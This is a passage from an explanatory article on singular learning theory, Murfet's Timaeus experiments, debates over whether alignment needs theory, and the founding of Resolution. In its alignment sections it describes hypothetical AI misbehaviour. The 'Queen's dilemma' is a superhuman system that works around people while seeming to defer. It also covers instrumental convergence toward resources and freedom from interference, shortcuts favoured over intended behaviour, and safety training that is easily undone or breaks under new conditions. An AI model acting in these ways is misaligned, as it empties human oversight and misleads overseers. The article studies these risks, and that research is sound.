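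In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and four colleagues, including Murfet, applied the method to Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, linked each token to those with the most similar values, and found 510 clusters with few links to tokens outside them. Some clusters separate uses of the same symbol, such as an asterisk that means multiplication and one that marks italics. Others group different words, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

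To explain the clusters, Gordon and colleagues used earlier work by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet, who had broken down next-token probabilities into separate patterns called modes. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, the same modes account for both, and their susceptibilities should be close. If a network has not learned the pattern that distinguishes two cases, they should fall in the same cluster.

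The clusters from Pythia-14M still held together in the largest model studied, which had 1.4 billion parameters, whereas random groups of tokens did not. But a fresh search in the larger models found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. The team suggested several causes, including the difficulty of sampling so many parameters. They also compared the original 510 clusters with features found by sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many parts, only a few of which are active at a time. They found that 259 clusters (50.8%) matched a feature in the related model Pythia-70M, which makes it unlikely that the clusters are artefacts of the method. However, the clusters are mostly about grammar, punctuation, code and mathematical notation, which are far from the goals or deceptive behaviour that alignment researchers would want to detect.

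### Patterning

Susceptibilities predict how a change in the data will affect the network's structure. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, turned the calculation round to find the change in the data that would produce a desired structure. If dh is a small change in the weights given to different examples and dμ is the resulting change in structure, then dμ = χ dh, where χ is now the whole table of susceptibilities. Solving for dh, with the smallest change that comes closest to the target, gives

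dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix.

They first tried to control the induction circuit in the same three-million-parameter design. The calculation identified the tokens that continue repeated phrases. They multiplied the loss on the strongest of these by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each setting. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier and more strongly. The models trained with 4 often had three induction heads, while the unmodified models had one or two.

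The change was only partly selective, because setting the factor to 0 also somewhat shifted the responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. They compared the loss of only one model of each kind on the original data, and it was lowest for the unmodified model and highest for the model with the factor at 0. The measurements took about 500 times as much compute as training the model. The main result is also unsurprising, since a network is unlikely to learn to continue repeated phrases when training doesn't reward it for doing so.

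The second experiment was a harder test, in which the task was to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, as (()()) is and )( is not. Wang and Murfet used a training set, designed by other researchers, that leaves out every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because a network that only counts will wrongly accept them.

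Both rules fit the data perfectly, so by Watanabe's theory the one with the lower LLC should be favored. Wang and Murfet looked for examples whose susceptibilities differed most between nesting and counting networks. One type was correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. They calculated that more of these examples would raise the nesting rule's LLC and leave the counting rule's about the same, and measurements confirmed this. They then trained 100 new networks on the changed data, and all 100 learned to count. Average accuracy on the omitted strings fell from 0.310 to 0.004.

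The attempt to favour nesting did less well. It used strings whose counts of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and in which the running count of closing brackets is the higher one for much of the string. Accuracy rose to 0.497, as intended, but the examples did not affect the LLC as predicted. They were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting rule, but they lowered the LLC of both rules, and lowered it much more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggested that the change in the data was too large for a calculation that assumes tiny changes. The method therefore picked useful examples in both directions, but its explanation of their effect was correct in only one. In January 2026 Timaeus planned to extend susceptibilities to models with up to 20 billion parameters. It also planned to use patterning on reward models, which score other models' answers during training, to stop them from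 rewarding superficial features such as formatting.

### Skalse's criticism: does the theory explain generalization?

A large network could fit its training data with many different functions, most of which would fail on new data, yet training usually finds one that works. Some introductions to singular learning theory seemed to explain this by saying that the posterior favours a low LLC, that a low LLC means a simple function, and that simple functions generalize. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who had worked on this puzzle, disputed the second step in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, posted on LessWrong in November 2023.

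Skalse's counterexample is a learner with 15 parameters that produces polynomials. The coefficient of x⁴ is one parameter, the coefficient of x³ is the product of two others, and so on, up to the constant term, which is the product of five. Given the single data point (1, 1), the simplest guess is the constant function 1. Skalse argued that the LLC is instead lowest at x⁴, because more of the parameters can vary there without changing the polynomial.

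The example needs correcting, because with enough data to tell the polynomials apart, λ is 5/2 for both functions, and only the weaker logarithmic factor in the volume formula favours x⁴. But his point does hold for λ itself in a learner with two parameters, f(x) = ax⁴ + b³. Near a = 1 and b = 0, which gives x⁴, the loss behaves like (a − 1)² + b⁶, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Near a = 0 and b = 1, which gives the constant 1, λ = 1. The theory therefore cannot guarantee that a low LLC means a simple function, since whether it does depends on how the learner's parameters are arranged.

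Murfet, replying under the post, agreed that such learners exist. He said the LLC measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter within a given model, which is different from the complexity of the function itself. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with so many parameters can generalize at all, when classical criteria suggest that it should not. But he thought it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize on the kinds of data people give them. At most, it reduced that question to why the LLC is low in those cases.

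Skalse answered that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also accepted that introductory posts about the theory had misled some readers, and said he had met people who thought it had settled the second question. He valued the theory as a way to understand phase transitions and the emergence of structure, and Skalse also expected it to be useful there.

The remaining disagreement was about what to study. Skalse believed that low LLCs probably do go with simple functions in neural networks, but he argued that anyone who assumes this no longer needs the theory, and that researchers would learn more by directly studying which functions a network's parameters produce. Another commenter sketched how the theory might support the assumption. If a network with three hidden units could have generated the data and the network being trained has four, the spare unit can vary in many ways without changing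 the output, which lowers the LLC. This would favour simple functions in real networks, although it helps with generalization only if small networks describe the world well.

A later study by outside researchers supports the link in one case. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) examined grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, learns the general rule. They derived formulas for the LLC in small networks that add numbers and keep the remainder after division by a prime, and found that the LLC is lower for the general solution than for the memorized one.

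### The gap between Bayesian learning and SGD

Watanabe's theorems describe the posterior as data accumulates, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and grokking can occur while the dataset stays the same. Even if the theory identifies the solution that a Bayesian learner would prefer, SGD may reach it slowly or not at all. Cullen and colleagues therefore used the theory to compare the solutions, and experiments to study when SGD moves between them. The estimated LLC tracked the onset of generalization, but they noted that earlier work with the LLC had not derived the delayed transition.

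Murfet conceded to Skalse that singular learning theory was not yet a theory of deep learning, and said he probably saw a bigger gap between Bayesian learning and SGD than Skalse did. Skalse considered the gap a minor problem because experiments had found that the two gave quite similar results. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize even though a general solution exists. Skalse replied that the posterior also gives the memorized solution some probability, so one would have to compare how often each occurs.

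Murfet's own work provides some evidence of a connection. In 2023 he, Chen, Wei and two colleagues found that very small networks jump between solutions under both Bayesian learning and SGD, and that the estimated LLC changes suddenly at the jumps. The bracket experiment is a stronger test, because Wang and Murfet used the posterior to choose data and ordinary training then shifted in the intended direction. Both results come from small models, and Wang and Murfet still describe the correspondence as a hypothesis.

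A related objection is that Watanabe's formulas become exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay by a critic of the approximation, the errors at realistic sample sizes could be enormous in networks with many parameters. In 2023, Murfet thought only experiments could settle this. The formula had worked surprisingly well with little data in very small networks, but he left open whether it would be informative for large language models.

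### An outside view in 2026

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (April 2026) argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory was already emerging from five bodies of research. They discussed developmental interpretability and singular learning theory separately from these five, in a paragraph among other approaches. They thought researchers in this community shared their goal of a fundamental theory of training that could give interpretability a rigorous basis, but used different tools, and they saw room for the two groups to exchange methods. They commented on the programme's aims and did not assess its experiments.

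## His case for theory in alignment, its critics and the move to Resolution

A worry about how current alignment methods might fail motivated the experiments at Timaeus. Murfet explained it to Filan in 2024 and credited the idea to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had written in 2022 that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". Soares meant that in unfamiliar conditions, an AI system's abilities may carry over while the good behaviour its developers trained into it does not. Murfet restated this as a problem about data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) developed the argument at length. Murfet was its last author, and his co-authors included Susan Wei and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts.

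### From training data to fragile alignment

Networks of different sizes, trained separately, often develop similar internal structures. Murfet concluded that patterns in the data largely determine the structures that form, since the data is what the networks have in common. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a study by Chughtai and colleagues as counterevidence.

Murfet calls a pattern deep if it explains much more of the data than other patterns do. In an example he took from Soares, a network that learns to count can use counting to interpret a great many scenes that otherwise have little in common. The idea is exact in deep linear networks, where one can split the relation between inputs and outputs into separate patterns and measure the strength of each by a number called its singular value. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that these networks learn the strongest patterns earliest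 and most robustly. For language models, this notion of depth is still informal.

Most alignment methods change the data a model learns from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare a model's answers, and further training rewards the kind they prefer. Reasoning and planning help with almost everything a model learns to do, while the patterns developers add for safety are narrower. Murfet therefore suspects that training embeds the safety patterns less deeply in the network. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite studies in which researchers easily undid the safety training of existing models. This fits Murfet's suspicion but does not show that depth is the cause.

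In the last step, conditions change greatly, as when a model moves from training to real-world use. If some structures must break, Murfet expects the shallow ones to break first, leaving a model that is still capable but no longer well behaved. He told Filan that this story motivated his work but did not yet have much support.

To test it, researchers would need to measure which structures can withstand a change in the data. Murfet thought the theory of how singularities deform might provide a way to do this. For example, the equation xy = 0 describes two crossing lines, but changing it to xy = h, for any nonzero h, however small, gives a smooth curve with no crossing. Other singularities keep some of their structure under certain changes. A change in the data changes the loss in a similar way, so he hoped that the geometry around a trained network would show which of its structures are fragile.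 The susceptibilities that Timaeus later measured are a first step, because they describe the response to very small changes.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also used Watanabe's free energy formula to argue that a perfect specification may not be enough. Suppose only the intended behaviour has the lowest possible loss on the training data. A shortcut that ignores the difficult cases has a slightly higher loss, but it may have a lower LLC because it is simpler. The Bayesian posterior then favours the shortcut until there are enough examples for the difference in loss to outweigh the difference in complexity.

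If the cases that expose the shortcut are a hundred times rarer, the difference in loss is a hundred times smaller. When the LLCs differ by 6, reducing the loss difference from 0.02 to 0.0002 keeps the shortcut favored until about 386,000 examples instead of about 2,300. The most persistent shortcuts are thus the ones that fail only in rare situations, which are also the hardest to find by testing.

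The danger in this argument comes from limited data, because the intended solution prevails when there is enough data. The argument also assumes that ordinary training resembles Bayesian learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Carroll and others as partial support. In it, transformers first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex and accurate one. But the simple solution in that experiment was the general rule and the complex one was memorization, so simplicity was not harmful.

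A model can also learn unwanted behaviour from accurate data. Resources and freedom from interference help with many goals, so a model may learn to seek both, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. In 2024 Murfet described a less obvious case, which he called the "Queen's dilemma". A superhuman system might learn from its data that people make worse decisions than it does. It might then begin to work around them while appearing to defer, leaving human oversight as a formality.

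### Does alignment need theory?

Murfet told Filan that he suspected it does. In his view, deep learning had succeeded because it was easy, at least compared with the areas of mathematics and physics he had worked in. Engineers did some fairly sensible things at a large scale, and the networks worked. He worried that people who had succeeded in this way would expect the same approach to work for alignment, and called this a groupthink error. He also thought empirical work had not yet helped alignment very much, though he acknowledged that the large AI companies might prove him wrong.

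Filan replied that many optimists, such as Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, had a different reason for their confidence. As he understood them, they think the key to alignment is already in the data and developers only need to find a way to use it. This argument is a more serious challenge to Murfet than mere overconfidence would be. If human values are a deep pattern in what people write, safety training may only need to bring out something the network has already learned well.

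Newer results also favour the empirical side. Anthropic asked AI agents to devise training methods that would reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with attempts to bypass safeguards. The agents' methods improved safety scores without reducing the model's abilities and beat ideas from experienced researchers. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and held up in a separate audit using long conversations. Murfet had found this kind of progress lacking in 2024. But the agents worked on failures that researchers already knew how to measure, while he is concerned about conditions that nobody can yet test.

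Geoffrey Irving, who later founded Resolution with Murfet and others, has argued about the same point for years. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, sketched their disagreement on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would still behave well when scaled up. Irving expected a break between human-level and superhuman systems, because all the training data come from one side of it. He recalled Sparrow, a DeepMind model that avoided racist statements when it answered factual questions. After his team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that more capable models generalize better. Irving partly agreed, but said developers were relying on this too much. He thought the companies' combination of character training, monitoring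 and models that help supervise other models could work, though nobody had a strong argument that it would.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues defend theory with the example of steam engines in the Industrial Revolution, which Hoogland (2025) also used in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Engineers built the first steam engines by trial and error. As they raised pressures and temperatures, accidents killed people, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The example supports the claim that theory matters under extreme conditions, but it also shows that a technology can develop considerably without it. Steam engineers could learn from explosions, whereas a failure with superintelligence might leave no chance to try again.

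RESI, a research institute whose founders include cryptographers, gives another reason for wanting theory, which is that testing can find failures but cannot establish that an important class of them is absent. Cryptographers deal with this by defining security exactly and proving, under stated assumptions, that a system meets the definition.

Other critics accept that understanding would help but doubt that it is achievable. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite Dan Hendrycks and Roman Yampolskiy for the view that networks may be too complex to understand deeply. On this view, effort should go to policy and to safeguards around deployed systems. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that interpretability researchers have already found meaningful structure in large models, but they concede that the level of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

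### Could the theory speed up dangerous AI?

According to *slt for ai safety*, a 2025 companion to the position paper, developers align models with essentially the same methods they use to make them more capable, and the main difference is the choice of data. This makes a theory of how data shape networks useful for alignment, but it could also help people build more powerful systems.

Murfet told Filan that his research would add little to the risk if AI could reach dangerous capabilities without any deep new insight, because those capabilities would arrive anyway. But if progress stalled at some fundamental obstacle, a better theory of learning might remove it, for example by helping engineers design new architectures. He thought the evidence so far suggested that no deep insight was needed, since capabilities had advanced with almost no theory.

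He said he would reconsider if progress stalled and theory seemed likely to restart it. He would also value theory less if empirical work at AI companies began to solve the core problems of alignment while capabilities stalled. Theory would then be less necessary for safety and more dangerous. Anthropic's results are some progress towards solving those problems, but capabilities have not stalled.

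He and his colleagues at Timaeus tried to choose directions that would help alignment more than capabilities, but he had no systematic way to weigh the two. A single theoretical advance can explain many experiments, so he warned that his answer might look foolish within six months. Without a strong argument against trying, he wanted to go ahead. He said it would be embarrassing to face catastrophe and then learn that a fairly small number of people could have prevented it by thinking hard for a few years.

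### From Sequent to Resolution

In June 2026, people from Timaeus and the Alignment Team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a nonprofit called Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau joined him from AISI, and Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. They planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, with a large office in Berkeley and researchers in London, Melbourne and elsewhere. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the launch in *Import AI 461*, saying that an independent group could raise the alarm about the leading AI companies.

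The organisation, which soon became Resolution, wants good reasons to expect a superintelligent system to be safe before anyone trains it. Those reasons could come from a better science of deep learning or from an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare given enough time and data. The founders plan to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then bring practice as close to those assumptions as they can. They do not expect to prove it for real neural networks.

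Murfet's field and Irving's complement each other. Irving works on scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people judge work that they could not judge alone. In one version, debate, two models argue and a judge rewards the winner. A proof that honesty is the best strategy in such a game would not help if training never led the models to it. Learning theory could show which strategies training will reach, and when and how to intervene. Oversight would still have to specify what behaviour to aim for.

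The founders gave two reasons for staying outside the AI companies. If they find that alignment is very hard, they want to be free to say so loudly. They also think that most safety research at the companies has narrowed to a few approaches, nearly all empirical, and that new employees would feel pressure to join the urgent work. As outsiders, they have less access to the newest models and to the details of how companies train them.

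Research directors run their own areas, including direction and hiring, and report to Irving. The launch post introduced Murfet as a member of the founding team and head of research at Timaeus, but gave him no separate title at the new organisation. It listed learning theory, including singular learning theory, as one of five research areas.

Two weeks after launching as Sequent, the founders announced a new name, Resolution. They had discovered that a friend and former colleague had started a formal verification company called Sequent about a month before them, and that company kept the name. "Resolution" refers to a method of finding proofs in logic and to the resolution of singularities, a technique that simplifies a singular shape by changing variables. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that such a change is always possible for a broad class of shapes, and Watanabe used this theorem to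 define and calculate λ.

For example, suppose the loss is x²y²(x + y)², which is zero on three lines that cross at the origin. Substituting y = vx turns it into x⁶v²(1 + v)². For a typical value of v, the loss is below ε when |x| is smaller than a multiple of ε^(1/6). The substitution multiplies areas by |x|, so the area of the low-loss region around the crossing is proportional to the square of that bound, ε^(1/3). So λ is 1/3 at the crossing, compared with 1/2 elsewhere on the lines.

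After changing its name, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is a base grant, which includes a small budget for funding other groups. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. For now, Resolution relies entirely on Coefficient Giving for money, which makes it independent of the AI companies. It competes with them for staff. In September 2026, it advertised salaries from $236,000 to $930,000 for the role of *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*.

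### Is there time?

The founders of Resolution think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, while a theory of deep learning might ordinarily take decades, so they aim to automate much of the research. They pointed to the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025, which made automated experiments practical, and to AI's recent successes in mathematics, such as the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. They also think theory makes automation safer, because a false idea must get past both a proof and an experiment. People can therefore let more AI systems work at once without checking every step.

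The founders acknowledged that the models of mid-2026 lacked the best researchers' judgement about which definitions to choose and which experiments to run, and that mistakes in these choices are hard to catch. They also acknowledged that a proof about a simplified model may not apply to a real one. They said they were not confident that automation would work in time, even if the AI systems were not trying to deceive anyone.

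Irving and Pfau had warned of this a month before the launch. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argued that automated research could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments even without sabotage. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard for people to judge, so errors could go unnoticed and affect the decision to release a system.

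An early result came in October 2026, when Resolution used AI agents to formalize the resolution of singularities in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 478* that a researcher first worked with agents on a 112-page plan. An AI system then directed other agents, which produced about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory. This is a real gain for Murfet's subject, but the task was unusually well suited to automation because the plan followed published proofs and Lean could reject any error. There is no similar way to check whether a new definition of a "deep" pattern is the right one.

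The results are less encouraging where such checks are missing. Arcadia Impact's Alignment Team reported in *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) that a system it had built to speed up its own research did not do so, although it was useful for studying how automated research fails. Resolution's philosophy team plans to examine whether researchers should delegate conceptual work to AI at all.

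Some of Resolution's own researchers share these doubts. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen announced a group, including Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, that studies the basic theory of minds and agents in the tradition of MIRI. The team joined partly to try using AI in its research, but Gillen said it was unclear how much this would help. He had also worried that automating alignment research might improve AI capabilities and so shorten the time available. His best guess was that Resolution would avoid such work, but he stressed that joining did not mean his team endorsed everything else the organisation does. He also thought that most AI safety research, including his own, would be of little use if superintelligence came soon, and that efforts to delay it should generally come first.

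Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, is more pessimistic. In an August 2026 debate with Irving (transcribed by gustaf, 2026, in *Transcript*), he said that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions. Irving strongly disagreed. But when 80,000 Hours asked Irving when AI development should slow down, he answered "Now", and added that a slowdown might need the agreement of fewer than ten people.

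The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman has since made a similar move to Murfet's. Immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, he announced that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety, and he then set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Timothy Gowers, who advises the institute, writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that Tsimerman readily admits an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more than better theory, especially in the short term. Tsimerman still wants mathematicians to help. Gowers estimates that if mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million.
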